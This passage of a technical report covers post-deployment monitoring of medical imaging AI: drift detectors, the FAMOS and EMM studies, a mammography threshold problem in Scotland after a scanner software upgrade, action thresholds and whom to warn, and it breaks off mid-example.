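Failed and missing runs are the easiest signal to interpret. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it developed itself and runs more than 10,000 times a week. The weekly number of runs dropped to zero for two of them. In one case, someone had changed the text description of a series of MRI images, so the routing software no longer recognised them. In the other, a change to the hospital's technical systems had cut off a prostate tool, which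 the team then retired because an alternative was already in use. A chart of accuracy on completed runs would not have shown either problem.

Counts are less informative for tools that hospitals seldom use. Three of Mayo's algorithms run three or four times a week on average. If requests arrive independently, such a tool will have no runs in 2% to 5% of weeks by chance. Counts also miss runs that finish normally but produce a useless result, such as an outline drawn around the wrong part of the body. Cook and colleagues rely on people to report such results.

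*Validation is not enough* followed four clinical AI systems in one large healthcare organisation and found that missing inputs and late data were early signs that a system was getting worse. Changes in data availability and timing were more closely associated with the decline than changes in the patients were. Findings from only four systems in one organisation are a reason to track such delays, but they don't prove that the delays cause the decline.

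Metadata can reveal a change from the first scan. Mayo's system sends an alert when a new scanner model appears or when a number, such as an acquisition setting, falls outside its previous range. The alerts don't show whether the tool works on the new scanner. They also depend on sites filling in fields that are optional in registries such as Assess-AI.

The centre monitors the images by using a separate model to convert each one into a list of numbers, called features, and then testing whether these features have changed. Zamzmi and colleagues simulated two months of monitoring with 100 images a day. Their method could distinguish chest X-rays from other X-rays, adults from children, and one public dataset from another. These are large changes, and a radiologist would notice the first two without a statistical test.

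The share of cases flagged is available for almost every tool, but it is a weak measure of accuracy. Suppose 20 sites together scan 4,000 heads a month, 10% of which show bleeding, with a tool that has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. They should expect 540 flags a month. If sensitivity falls to 80%, they should expect 500, a drop of less than two standard deviations. In that month's labeled data, missed bleeds would number 80 instead of 40, a rise of nearly seven standard deviations. A rise in bleeding from 10% to 11% of scans would hide most of the drop in flags. If specificity instead slipped to 94% when sensitivity fell, the tool would flag 536 scans instead of 540 while missing twice as many bleeds.

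Scores contain more information than flags, because a bleed whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.70 may still be above the threshold. A common way to compare them is the population stability index, which sorts the scores into bins and compares each bin's share now (a) with its share at baseline (b):

index = sum over all bins of (a − b) × ln(a ÷ b)

Users often treat a value above 0.2 as an alarm. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) applied this rule to the columns of a non-medical dataset on people's incomes, over 30 simulated days in which nothing changed. With 50 cases a day, it raised a false alarm every day, and with 100 cases, on 29 days. With 200 cases, it did so on fewer than two days, and with more than 200, on almost none. Small samples cause false alarms because, with ten bins and 50 cases, chance alone produces an average index of about 9 ÷ 50, or 0.18. This makes the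 index unsuitable for daily data at a small hospital.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, raised less than one false alarm in 30 days at every sample size. The detailed results show the same counts with and without a Bonferroni correction, so they don't support Singh's conclusion that the correction greatly reduces false alarms. The correction is still sensible in principle, because without it a centre that tested six signals at 20 sites every day at the 5% level would expect six false alarms a day.

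*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays. When the researchers gave the model images from another manufacturer's machines, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected a change in its scores, and its accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, also fell.

### FAMOS in two NHS trusts

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, by Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (September 2026), tests a federated system that tracks images, outputs and users' behaviour together.

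The team ran stored chest X-rays from before September 2024 through two commercial tools at two NHS trusts, 898 at site 1 and 564 at site 2. The team selected the X-rays to include enough patients of each sex, age group and season, among other things, so the sample did not reflect the ordinary flow of patients. Neither manufacturer updated its tool during the study. Results reached the dashboard an average of 20 seconds after an image arrived.

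For the images, a Microsoft model called RAD-DINO converted each X-ray into features, which the team condensed into 27 numbers. From these they calculated Hotelling's T², which measures how far an X-ray is from the average and gives more weight to deviations in numbers that normally vary little. At site 1, 78 X-rays (8.7%) exceeded the limit. The team had based this limit on the 90th percentile of repeated resamples of the same X-rays, so it was bound to flag a little under 10% of them, whatever their quality. Because the test compared each X-ray with the rest of the same set, it found unusual X-rays rather than a change over time.

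Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the outliers reflected real problems with image quality, but their breakdown covers 66 X-rays, which would be 85% of the 78 outliers. Bad positioning affected 43 of the 66, implants or medical devices 16, and artefacts 12, with some X-rays in more than one category. Finding these problems is useful to a radiology department because staff can repeat a badly positioned X-ray. But Luis and colleagues don't report how many of the other 820 X-rays had the same problems, or whether the tools made more mistakes on the outliers.

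To monitor the outputs, the team used CUSUM charts, adjusted for each patient's age and sex, to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that a tool would report each finding. The first tool began to report one kind of lung opacity more often, and calcification of the aortic arch and an "unfolded" aorta less often. The second reported masses in the middle of the chest more often. All the other charts stayed within their limits.

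These four signals may be due to chance. The team set every limit to give a 5% chance of a false alarm and did not correct for the number of charts. If each tool reported 20 findings, monitoring both directions would require 80 charts, and chance alone would produce about four signals. Neither tool changed, so the only other explanation is a change in the patients or the images.

The third part of the study followed eight readers, four at each site, over ten sessions in three months. Each reader judged 18 X-rays per session and could only accept or reject the AI's whole output. At site 1, where the readers were experienced reporting radiographers, agreement started at about 72% and showed no trend. At site 2, where they were senior trainee radiologists, agreement rose from about 70% to a fitted 83% by the tenth session (p = 0.02).

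In the abstract, the team interprets this rise as a sign of growing automation bias. They are rightly more careful in the main text, because without labels nobody can tell whether the readers had become careless or had learned that the tool was usually right. The X-rays also differed between sessions, and the team did not account for their difficulty. When the team charted each site 2 reader separately, one drifted towards more agreement and another towards less, and neither crossed the limits.

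The study covered monitoring in two trusts but has no image or output results for site 2. The platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the site 2 data were gone by the time the team extracted them. A centre should keep these data at least until the labels have arrived and someone has compared the two, which may take several years for a cancer tool.

The study carries less weight as an independent test because its authors' affiliations include both Newton's Tree, the company that developed FAMOS, and Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust, its partner in the pilot. The trust's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* identifies these roles. *Newton’s Tree’s Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS)*, a page on the UK government's website, describes the service as part of the company's own platform.

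More importantly, Luis and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They studied whether hospitals could run such a system and showed that hospitals can. No one has yet tested whether the system would find a failing tool.

### Drift detectors and lost accuracy

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) compared drift detection directly with model accuracy in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, using 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. They trained a model to recognise 14 findings and used software to extract the labels from radiology reports. When COVID-19 arrived, a method that combined image features with the model's outputs detected the change after a delay, but the model's area under the ROC curve, averaged over all findings, stayed about the same.

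They also simulated changes by adding patients of a particular kind, and the average again stayed stable in most cases. A stable average doesn't show that nobody was harmed. When they changed the mix of hospitals, average scores moved by less than 3%, but results for individual findings moved more.

The detectors needed many images. When the researchers increased the share of men, a sample of 500 never gave a significant result, and a sample of 4,000 did so only when they replaced 40% of it with additional men. Sensitivity also differed between age groups. With 4,000 images, 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 were enough to trigger the combined detector, but it took 30% more patients over 65. A centre that relied on this detector would notice a change among young adults much sooner than a change among the elderly, who have most of the X-rays.

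In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) trained a model to find diabetic eye disease serious enough to refer, using part of a set of 130,486 retinal images. The model had a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 98%. They then simulated a hospital that saw only one kind of patient or image. Their best detector was a second neural network trained to tell the new images from the old ones. If it can tell them apart better than chance, the images have changed. To compare detection with harm, the table shows how often this detector found each change in samples of 500 images and how well the eye disease model performed on the new group.

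| New images come only from | Change detected | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merely adequate photographs | 100% of runs | 66% | 97% |
| Patients with other conditions, such as cataract | 100% | 82% | 96% |
| Latin American patients | Nearly 100% | 66% | 98% |
| Patients of African descent | 100% | 63% | 98% |
| Asian patients | 100% | 60% | 98% |
| White patients | 100% | 54% | 99% |
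| Women | 79%, after training on 30,000 images | 66% | 98% |

The detector caught six of the changes almost every time. Sensitivity fell by between 3 and 12 points in three of them and stayed the same or rose in the other three, but the alarm would have looked the same in all six. The figures for smaller groups are imprecise, but the contrast between Latin American and White patients is large enough to show that detectable changes can affect sensitivity differently.

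Harmful changes could also go undetected. With only 50 images, the same detector missed 28% of the changes in ethnicity on average, and a method based on a different statistic missed 66%. The choice of method mattered even with 500 images, as the second method detected the change in photograph quality in only 42% of runs.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict death within two weeks, using the health records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their detector, which looks for changes in the distribution of the model's outputs, responded to changes in age, admission source and type of hospital. It also responded when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. After these changes, the area under the ROC curve for patients with respiratory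 disease was 0.12 lower.

When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, the detector found no change. The article does not report whether accuracy changed, so the switch may have been harmless, or the detector may have missed a change that mattered. A comparison of the whole first phase of the pandemic with earlier data also found no change, although a 14-day moving window detected one in April 2020. A long window can dilute a brief change in the inputs, just as it can in a chart of accuracy.

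In Toronto, the detected changes generally came with a loss of accuracy in the whole population or in some groups, but the result could depend on the measure. When the researchers moved a model from community to academic hospitals, the area under the ROC curve for younger patients rose by 0.07, but the area under the precision–recall curve, which combines positive predictive value with sensitivity, fell by 0.26. The study also reports that updating the model after drift alarms raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.44 during the pandemic. That is hard to believe because the maximum is 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, little better than chance.

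No study here provides a rate of harmless alarms or missed failures that a hospital could apply to its own tools. Koch and colleagues' figure of three out of six depends on which changes they chose to simulate, and real changes don't occur in those proportions. A centre can estimate its own rates by recording every drift alarm for a few years and labelling random samples of scans, both after each alarm and from periods without alarms.

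### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some newer methods try to estimate accuracy itself. If a tool assigns a 90% probability to its result on each of 100 scans, and its probabilities are reliable, about 90 of those results should be correct. But models are often overconfident, especially about rare conditions. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues correct the confidence separately for each class, such as "bleeding" and "no bleeding", before calculating the estimate. They report accurate estimates on medical and everyday images after changes in how the images were taken.

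This approach works only if the correction remains valid after the data change. *Validation is not enough* reports that predicted probabilities often became less reliable before the ability to rank patients declined. An estimate based on those probabilities could therefore be wrong just when the centre needs it.

Without labels, ranking models may be easier than measuring how well one performs. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models at a new hospital without labels. At best, its ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the true ranking, which for six models means that only two adjacent models were swapped. Such a ranking could help a hospital choose a model, but even the best of the six might not be good enough, and estimating performance without labels is an open problem, according to the paper.

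*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes D3M, a method that tracks disagreement between models instead of testing for every change in the data. This should make it less likely to react to harmless drift. Its developers can prove that it detects a harmful change if the change meets certain assumptions. However, D3M has to train on the monitored model's internal features, so a hospital couldn't use it on a sealed commercial product without the manufacturer's help.

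### Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model

Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM) also uses disagreement, but needs only the tool's final answer. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five neural networks to find brain bleeds, using up to 18,370 head CTs from a public dataset. Each network analyzes the same scan as the commercial tool and answers yes or no. The share of networks that agree with the tool, from none to all five, is the measure of confidence in the tool's answer for that scan.

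| Tool's result | More confidence | Same confidence | Less confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 of 5 agree | 3 or 4 | 0 to 2 |
| Not flagged | 5 of 5 agree | 1 to 4 | 0 |

The limits differ because the team set them according to how accurate the tool was at each level of agreement. A radiologist who sees "less confidence" would ignore the tool's result and read the scan as usual.

The team tested EMM with an FDA-cleared tool on 2,919 other head CTs, 45% of which showed bleeding. The tool was wrong on 592 of them. When all five networks agreed with it, it was wrong 8.5% of the time (138 of 1,617 scans). When at least one disagreed, it was wrong 35% of the time (454 of 1,302), so disagreement is a useful sign that a result needs checking.

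But all five of EMM's networks agreed with the tool on 138 of its 592 errors (23%). The article's counts match the size of the dataset only if "positive" and "negative" describe the tool's answers. On that reading, the tool missed 532 of 1,315 bleeds, and all five networks also missed 117 of them. The signal would have falsely reassured the radiologist about these patients. Most of the shared errors involved very small bleeds or features that looked like bleeding, such as calcification. Adding more networks of the same kind may not help much, since performance levelled off at four or five networks and about 10,000 training scans.

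Fang and colleagues also calculated what would happen if radiologists reviewed every "less confidence" result and always got it right. In each cell below, the first figure is the relative improvement in accuracy and the second is the share of unnecessary reviews.

| Scans with bleeding | Flagged scans | Unflagged scans |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7%, 0.89% | 3.4%, 1.1% |
| 15% | 11%, 0.45% | 1.4%, 1.3% |
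| 5% | 38%, 0.14% | 0.41%, 1.4% |

EMM is therefore much better at detecting false alarms than missed bleeds when bleeding is uncommon. The gains are also a best case because they depend on radiologists always being right.

A monitoring centre would be more interested in whether agreement changes over time. The team suggests tracking it daily, weekly or monthly, but did not test this. If an update made the commercial tool less accurate, disagreement should rise, because the five networks would stay the same. If a scanner upgrade made small bleeds harder to see, all six models might miss them, and agreement could even increase. If the upgrade made only the five networks less accurate, the centre would get a false alarm about the commercial tool.

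### Which signals justify action

The centre should act according to whether someone can confirm the fault without knowing the patients' diagnoses.

| What the centre sees | What to do |
|---|---|
| No results, results attached to the wrong patients, or default values in place of real measurements | Stop using the output at the affected sites until someone has repaired the fault |
| Scans that the tool was not approved to read, such as children's scans in an adult tool | Stop using the output for those scans |
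| A tool that suddenly flags nothing or almost everything | Stop at the affected sites while someone checks the settings and the data feed |
| A new scanner, or a lasting change in features, scores, the share flagged or disagreement | Collect more labels from the affected sites or patients |
| A lasting change in how often readers accept the output | Have experts who can't see the output label a random sample |
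| One unusual image or one disputed result | Read that scan without relying on the tool |

An immediate stop is reasonable in the first two rows because a technician can verify the fault in minutes, and the hospital loses little by switching off output it can't use. The third row is less certain, but with 100 scans a day, 10% of them showing bleeding, a working tool would almost never go a day without a flag. Where the tool reports scans without a radiologist, the hospital should also pause it for any new scanner until labels show that it works on that scanner.

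For the other changes, the extra labels should cover both flagged and unflagged scans. About 69 bleeds from the affected group are enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. If radiology reports already provide surrogate labels within a day, the centre should spend its money on expert adjudication, because the change in images or patients may also have made the reports less reliable.

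Kore and colleagues point out that a drift alarm can also mean that the audit sample is out of date. Suppose a tool is right for 92% of men and 80% of women, and the centre audits 90 men and 10 women a month because that used to be the patient mix. The audit shows an accuracy of 90.8%. If nine in ten patients are now women, the tool's real accuracy is 81.2%, but the audit will keep showing 90.8% until someone changes the sample.

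Several early signals moving together are not much stronger evidence of degradation than one, because a single event such as a scanner upgrade can change the metadata, the features, the scores and the share of scans flagged on the same day, whether or not the tool makes more mistakes. These signals don't contain the patient's diagnosis, so they can't show whether the tool's answers are still right. The centre should not cut back its routine random sample when all of them are steady, because a tool can flag 134 scans instead of 135 and miss twice as many bleeds.

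## Investigating an alarm and warning users

An alarm doesn't show why a result has crossed its limit, or whether patients are in danger. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, held a workshop on AI monitoring in March 2025. According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, participants stressed that a dashboard can identify a hazardous situation but can't determine whether an error has occurred. Someone has to investigate, and the literature offers little help. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, an account of a model that Mayo Clinic introduced in 2018, notes that authors who mention the problems of long-term maintenance typically acknowledge them without describing how they solved them.

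### From alarm to decision

A sensible procedure starts with the checks that cost least:

1. Check the data feed. Count the records, failed runs and missing labels from each site, and look for changed thresholds and versions.
2. Check the labels. Rerun the language model on reports that experts have already classified.
3. Review cases in which the tool and the label disagree.
4. Split the results by scanner, software version and patient group.
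5. Estimate the harm to patients if nothing changes.
6. Decide what to do.
7. Inform everyone who has to act.
8. Confirm that performance has recovered.

The centre should not wait for the fourth step before telling anyone. If the first check shows that a site's tool has stopped producing results, the site needs to know within the hour.

Suppose 20 sites see 400 bleeds a month on head CTs, and their tool normally misses 40. In March it misses 60. The data feed is intact and the language model classifies the test reports as it did before. The investigator then splits the results and finds that five sites upgraded the software on one scanner model at the start of March.

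| | Bleeds | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sites with the upgraded scanner | 100 | 30 | 70% |
| Fifteen other sites | 300 | 30 | 90% |
| All sites | 400 | 60 | 85% |

Chance would almost never produce a gap this large between two groups chosen in advance. But an investigator who tries enough groups will eventually find one that looks bad, so she should test the explanation on evidence other than the data that suggested it. If the upgrade caused the extra misses, they should have begun on the day each site installed it, and they should continue in the next two weeks of scans. The most direct test is to rebuild the same scans with the old software and run both sets through the tool, which technicians can do if the scanner has kept its raw data.

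Some alarms reflect changes in how users behave. In the FAMOS pilot, the trainees at one hospital agreed with the AI more often over time, while the mostly experienced readers at the other did not. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes this as over-reliance and names fatigue, time pressure, distraction and inexperience as contributing factors, though nobody can confirm over-reliance without labels. Some of the trainees' sessions also took place at night or in the early morning, while the other readers all worked from nine to five, so the pilot can't show whether experience or working hours mattered. It suggests that an investigator should ask for the staff rota as well as the scanner's service log.

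### Reviewing cases without sending names

Somebody has to look at the scan to learn why the tool and the label disagree, and the centre doesn't have it. In Assess-AI, the review takes place inside the hospital. The site translates the registry's code back into a patient's examination. A reviewer then opens the scan, the radiology report and the AI output side by side in the Forensics App, which runs on the site's own ACR Connect installation. Coombs and colleagues write that the reviewer can send feedback to the registry from there.

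Anyone copying this design should limit the feedback to the code and a reason from a fixed list, because a free-text comment could contain a name. A short list is enough:

- The tool was wrong.
- The radiologist's report was wrong.
- The report was right, but the language model misread it.
- The report was too vague to give a label.
- The tool received the wrong scan or an incomplete one.

Seeing the scan, the report and the AI output together helps a reviewer understand an error, but it is a poor way to judge whether the report or the AI was right, because she already knows both answers. It is better for her to read the scan before opening the other two. She should not review her own reports.

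She should also review some cases from before the alarm. Bad labels always cause some of the disagreement, so finding a few in March doesn't show that they caused the alarm. If label errors account for one in ten apparent misses in both February and March, they are not the cause, but if their share jumped to half in March, they probably are. She should also include a random sample of unflagged scans on which the tool and the label agree, to find bleeds that both missed.

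FAMOS divides access in a similar way. According to MHRA, a hospital can examine its own data in detail, a manufacturer sees only anonymised trends for its own products, and oversight bodies see combined trends across products and sites. This protects patients, but the manufacturer's engineers will probably need some of the failed scans to fix the tool. Hospitals should agree in advance on how to release de-identified scans, because negotiating this after an alarm could take longer than the investigation.

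### A mammography software upgrade in Scotland

A breast-screening study in north-east Scotland shows how an investigation can work on real data. Researchers from the University of Aberdeen and the local health board, NHS Grampian, ran Mia, a commercial AI made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 stored screening examinations from April 2016 to March 2019. Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1 and recommends recalling the woman for further tests if the score reaches a threshold. The study was retrospective, so it did not affect anyone's care.

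The first problem, apparent immediately, was that Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women at the manufacturer's preset threshold of 0.1117, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Mia still ranked women with cancer above healthy women very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95. The threshold was wrong for this equipment, a Hologic model on which nobody had evaluated Mia before. Kheiron used a calibration set of 16,204 examinations to calculate a new threshold of 0.2938.

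The new threshold exposed a second problem. The researchers plotted the recall rate over time and found that it had jumped on four of the five mammography machines, at a different date on each. They checked the image headers, where each machine records its settings, and found that the jumps coincided with a software upgrade from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, did not get the upgrade during the study.

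| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |
| First reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

This timing is strong evidence that the upgrades caused the rise in recalls. Mia had not changed during the study. A sudden change in the women attending would have been unlikely to coincide with each machine's upgrade, and it should have affected the human readers too. Because the machines were upgraded on different dates, the screening service could separate the effect of the upgrade from other changes, as a monitoring centre can with a staged release. In live use, a few days of screening would have been enough to detect the rise, since it meant 30 recalls per 100 women instead of 11. Detecting it would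 have required the software version from the image header, but no cancer diagnoses.

Kheiron then set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. On the 45,444 examinations not used for calibration, the effect was large:

| | Preset threshold | One threshold per software version | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 21,929 (48.3%) | 5,896 (13.0%) | 2,446 (5.4%) |
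| Cancers found, of 303 | 298 (98.3%) | 277 (91.4%) | 261 (86.1%) |

The correction spared 16,033 women a recall recommendation but made the AI miss 21 more cancers, about one for every 760 women spared. This trade-off is reasonable, particularly if human readers also examine every mammogram. But the AI's 13% recall rate was still well above the 9% that UK screening standards accept for the service as a whole, so it was not ready to decide on its own.

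The study provides weaker evidence that sensitivity recovered after the upgrade. Only 66 of the 450 cancers found at screening in the full dataset came from upgraded machines, so the overall sensitivity of 91.4% mostly reflects women screened before the upgrade. Kheiron needed an extra 35 post-upgrade cancers just to calculate a stable threshold.

Google's breast-screening AI had a similar problem in a trial at 12 London sites, which also had no effect on care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that after about two weeks, the AI's recall rates at the two screening services were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team had decided beforehand that the AI's rate should not exceed the first reader's by more than two percentage points, so they raised the threshold. The AI's rates then fell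 to 6.7% and 10%, while the human rate was 4.7% at both services. One service just met the target and the other missed it by more than three points. The cause was less clear than in Scotland, because newer machines, a different mix of cases and a change in the human readers' habits coincided.

### Correcting the scores automatically

Kheiron's thresholds in Scotland depended on labelled cancers, which take time to collect. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) propose a correction that needs no labels. Their affiliations include Kheiron, but they tested the method on a simpler model than Mia.

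The method assumes that a change in the machine shifts the scores but leaves patients in the same order. It compares a reference set of old scores with a set from the changed machine, and replaces each new score with the old score at the same rank:

corrected score = the reference score with the same percentile as the new score

For example, if a new score of 0.60 is higher than 90% of the new scores, and 0.35 was higher than 90% of the old ones, the method converts 0.60 to 0.35. The clinical threshold does not change.

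Roschewitz and colleagues tested this on mammograms from three makes of machine new to the model. On one, sensitivity plus specificity rose from 1.30 to 1.65, where 2 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance. On the other two, the sum hardly changed, but the method restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. As few as 250 examinations from a new machine were enough. They also simulated a software upgrade by sharpening the images. This suddenly shifted the balance, and the method quickly corrected it using scores from the previous two weeks.

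The correction can do serious damage if something other than a machine fault changed the scores. The CT tool normally flags 135 of 1,000 scans. Suppose a hospital becomes a trauma centre and the number of scans with bleeding doubles from 100 to 200 per 1,000. The method would correct the additional high scores as if a machine fault had caused them, bringing the number flagged back to about 135. Even if every flag were correct, the tool would find only about 135 of the 200 bleeds, a sensitivity of about 67.5%.

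The method also can't repair a tool that can no longer tell sick patients from healthy ones, because it never changes how the tool ranks them. Worse, it would make the share of flagged scans look normal again, which removes an early sign of trouble. A centre that uses the method should therefore keep charting the uncorrected scores.

Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They advise against automatic correction when the cause is uncertain, and suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it so that people can look for other explanations. This delay is worthwhile, and in Scotland it would have been long enough to read the image headers.

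### Two thresholds for action

The participants in the March 2025 workshop came from industry, the NHS, regulators and universities. Their discussion is not MHRA policy, but it covers how large a change should make somebody act, which most monitoring plans do not specify.

One proposal was to set a benchmark and have the manufacturer investigate any significant deviation from it, for example 5%. Some participants worried that a threshold set too low could lead to frequent updates to the AI model, which may make drift worse. Others noted that a threshold does not have to be perfectly calibrated if it gets an expert's attention.

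A flat 5% threshold is a poor rule, because what a 5% change means depends on the measure and the number of cases. If 20 sites do 4,000 head scans a month between them and the tool flags 540, chance alone moves the total by more than 5% in about one month in five. At a single site with 27 flags a month, this happens in about three months out of four. For pooled sensitivity, by contrast, a fall of five percentage points is more than three standard deviations and well worth investigating. MHRA's account of the proposal also leaves unclear whether the 5% is relative or in percentage points.

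The better idea from the workshop was to have two thresholds, a lower one for closer monitoring and a higher one for intervention. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 review, similarly recommends separate warning and stop thresholds. For the 20 sites with 400 bleeds a month, they could look like this:

| Misses in a month | Action | Chance of reaching it if sensitivity is 90% | 85% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
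| 52 or more | Investigate and collect more labels | 3% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 72 or more | Decide within a day whether to restrict or pause the tool | Almost 0% | 5% | 85% |

The lower threshold would cause a needless investigation about once every two and a half years, which is acceptable. However, the 60 misses in March would reach only the lower threshold, even though the tool was missing 30% of bleeds on one scanner. Once an investigation has isolated a group, the centre has to judge that group's sensitivity separately. Participants also pointed out that the intervention threshold must be low enough to leave time to prevent the harm.

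They leaned towards local thresholds, which each hospital would set as part of its clinical risk management. This agrees with ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, which advises against universal thresholds because devices and circumstances differ so much. Local thresholds also allow for differences in how hospitals use the same tool. But if every hospital set its own threshold, one could choose a threshold so lax that it never had to act, and the centre couldn't compare results. A sensible compromise is to set a common minimum for the product and let hospitals choose stricter thresholds.

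### Who has to act

A threshold is useful only if someone is responsible for responding when it is crossed. The MHRA warns that staff may see a problem on a dashboard and not act because no one knows who is accountable. Under UK rules, manufacturers are ultimately responsible for post-market surveillance, but some workshop participants doubted that they could control risks that arise only inside a hospital. Manufacturers and hospitals each complained that the other did not engage. NHS England's standards for managing the clinical risks of health software are legally binding but have no specified enforcement powers.

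The problem also exists outside the UK. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, found that most institutions monitored their models with ad hoc methods. A senior clinician at a large academic centre recalled that they had monitored nothing about five years earlier and had then settled for one check a year.

Workshop participants were interested in a standard for contracts that would have manufacturers and hospitals evaluate products together on site. Such a contract should name one person at each organisation who can decide how to respond to an alarm, set a deadline for the decision, and specify what happens if nobody decides by then. For example, if the site has not responded within 24 hours of an alarm above the intervention threshold, the site's software could stop showing the tool's results for the affected scanner.

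### Choosing a response

| Response | When it is suitable | Harm it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to users | Clinicians check every case anyway | Users ignore it, or stop trusting the tool where it still works |
| Second reader | The affected group is small and misses are dangerous | Staff have less time for other patients |
| Changed threshold | Scores have shifted, but the tool still ranks patients well | More misses or more false alarms |
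| Rollback to the previous version | The decline began with an update of the tool | The old version's faults return |
| Pause | The output is unusable, or worse than having no tool | Patients lose help that the tool still gave |
| Retraining | The tool can no longer tell sick patients from healthy ones | Months of delay, and possibly new faults |

Pausing the tool can be worse than doing nothing, even though it seems the safest choice. Suppose radiologists working alone overlook 8% of bleeds. With the tool, they overlook 3% of the bleeds it flags and 23% of those it doesn't, partly because unflagged bleeds are harder to see and partly because the missing flag reassures them. If the tool's sensitivity is 90%, they overlook 5% of bleeds overall. Suppose also that a warning makes them more careful with unflagged scans, so they overlook 15% of the bleeds the tool misses instead of 23%.

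| Bleeds overlooked per 100 | Tool's sensitivity is 80% | Tool's sensitivity is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 7 | 9 |
| Warning that radiologists follow | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Pause | 8 | 8 |

With these figures, a pause is better than doing nothing only when sensitivity is below 75%. A warning is better than either, but only if people follow it. These results depend on invented percentages, so a hospital should estimate its own. It can measure radiologists' performance without the tool during the silent run before launch, and their performance with it by having experts read a random sample of cases.

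A second reader is effective but takes a lot of time. The five sites with the upgraded scanner perform about 1,000 head CTs a month, and the tool leaves about 885 of them unflagged. Rereading these at three minutes each would take 44 hours a month and could find about seven overlooked bleeds. That is probably worth doing for a few weeks at five sites. Doing it at all 20 sites would take about 175 hours a month, most of them spent on scans from scanners that had no fault.

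Changing the threshold worked in Scotland because the scores had shifted but the ranking remained good. If the ranking has deteriorated, lowering the threshold can recover the missed cases only by adding many false alarms. Rolling back a bad update is often the quickest remedy if the manufacturer still supports the old version, but it does not fix a fault that began with the scanner.

Retraining should be the last step. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises finding the precise cause first, because the cause determines whether the model needs new training data, recalibration or a different design. The review of pathology AI likewise treats retraining as one possible response to a shift, after an investigation. Only the manufacturer can retrain a commercial product, and it may need a regulator's agreement.

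In the example, the five sites should keep the tool, warn their radiologists and have someone read the unflagged scans a second time. If radiologists do not change how they read, the sites should pause the tool on that scanner.

### Whom to warn and how fast

PRECISE-AI, the US research programme on monitoring, plans to notify clinicians, developers, hospital administrators and regulators when a tool degrades, according to ARPA-H. The programme does not require detection in real time, but ARPA-H expects that effective communication with clinical staff will have to be nearly immediate. The different recipients need different things:

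| Recipient | What they need | When |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician using the tool | One sentence beside the tool's result, on affected scans only | As soon as the site has decided, and within a day |
| Site's AI lead | The full warning, the codes of the cases to review, and a phone call | Within hours of the alarm, even if the cause is unknown |
| Other sites with the same version or scanner | The suspected fault and how to check for it | The same day |
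| Developer | Results by site, version and scanner, and a request for error logs | The same day |
| Sites without the version or the scanner | A line in the monthly report | At the next report |

These times are suggestions for a tool that looks for emergencies. A week may be soon enough for one that measures bone density.

The AI lead should hear about an alarm before the clinicians do, because many alarms are false and only the site can check its own settings. Clinicians should hear only about faults that change what they should do. The other sites need early notice because they may be about to install the same upgrade and can postpone it with little disruption. The developer should not be able to delay or edit the warning, but it should have the chance to correct factual errors the same day. Reports to regulators have their own legal deadlines.

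For the example, the full warning could read:

> **Head CT bleed tool 3.2 is missing more bleeds on Model K scanners with software 5**
>
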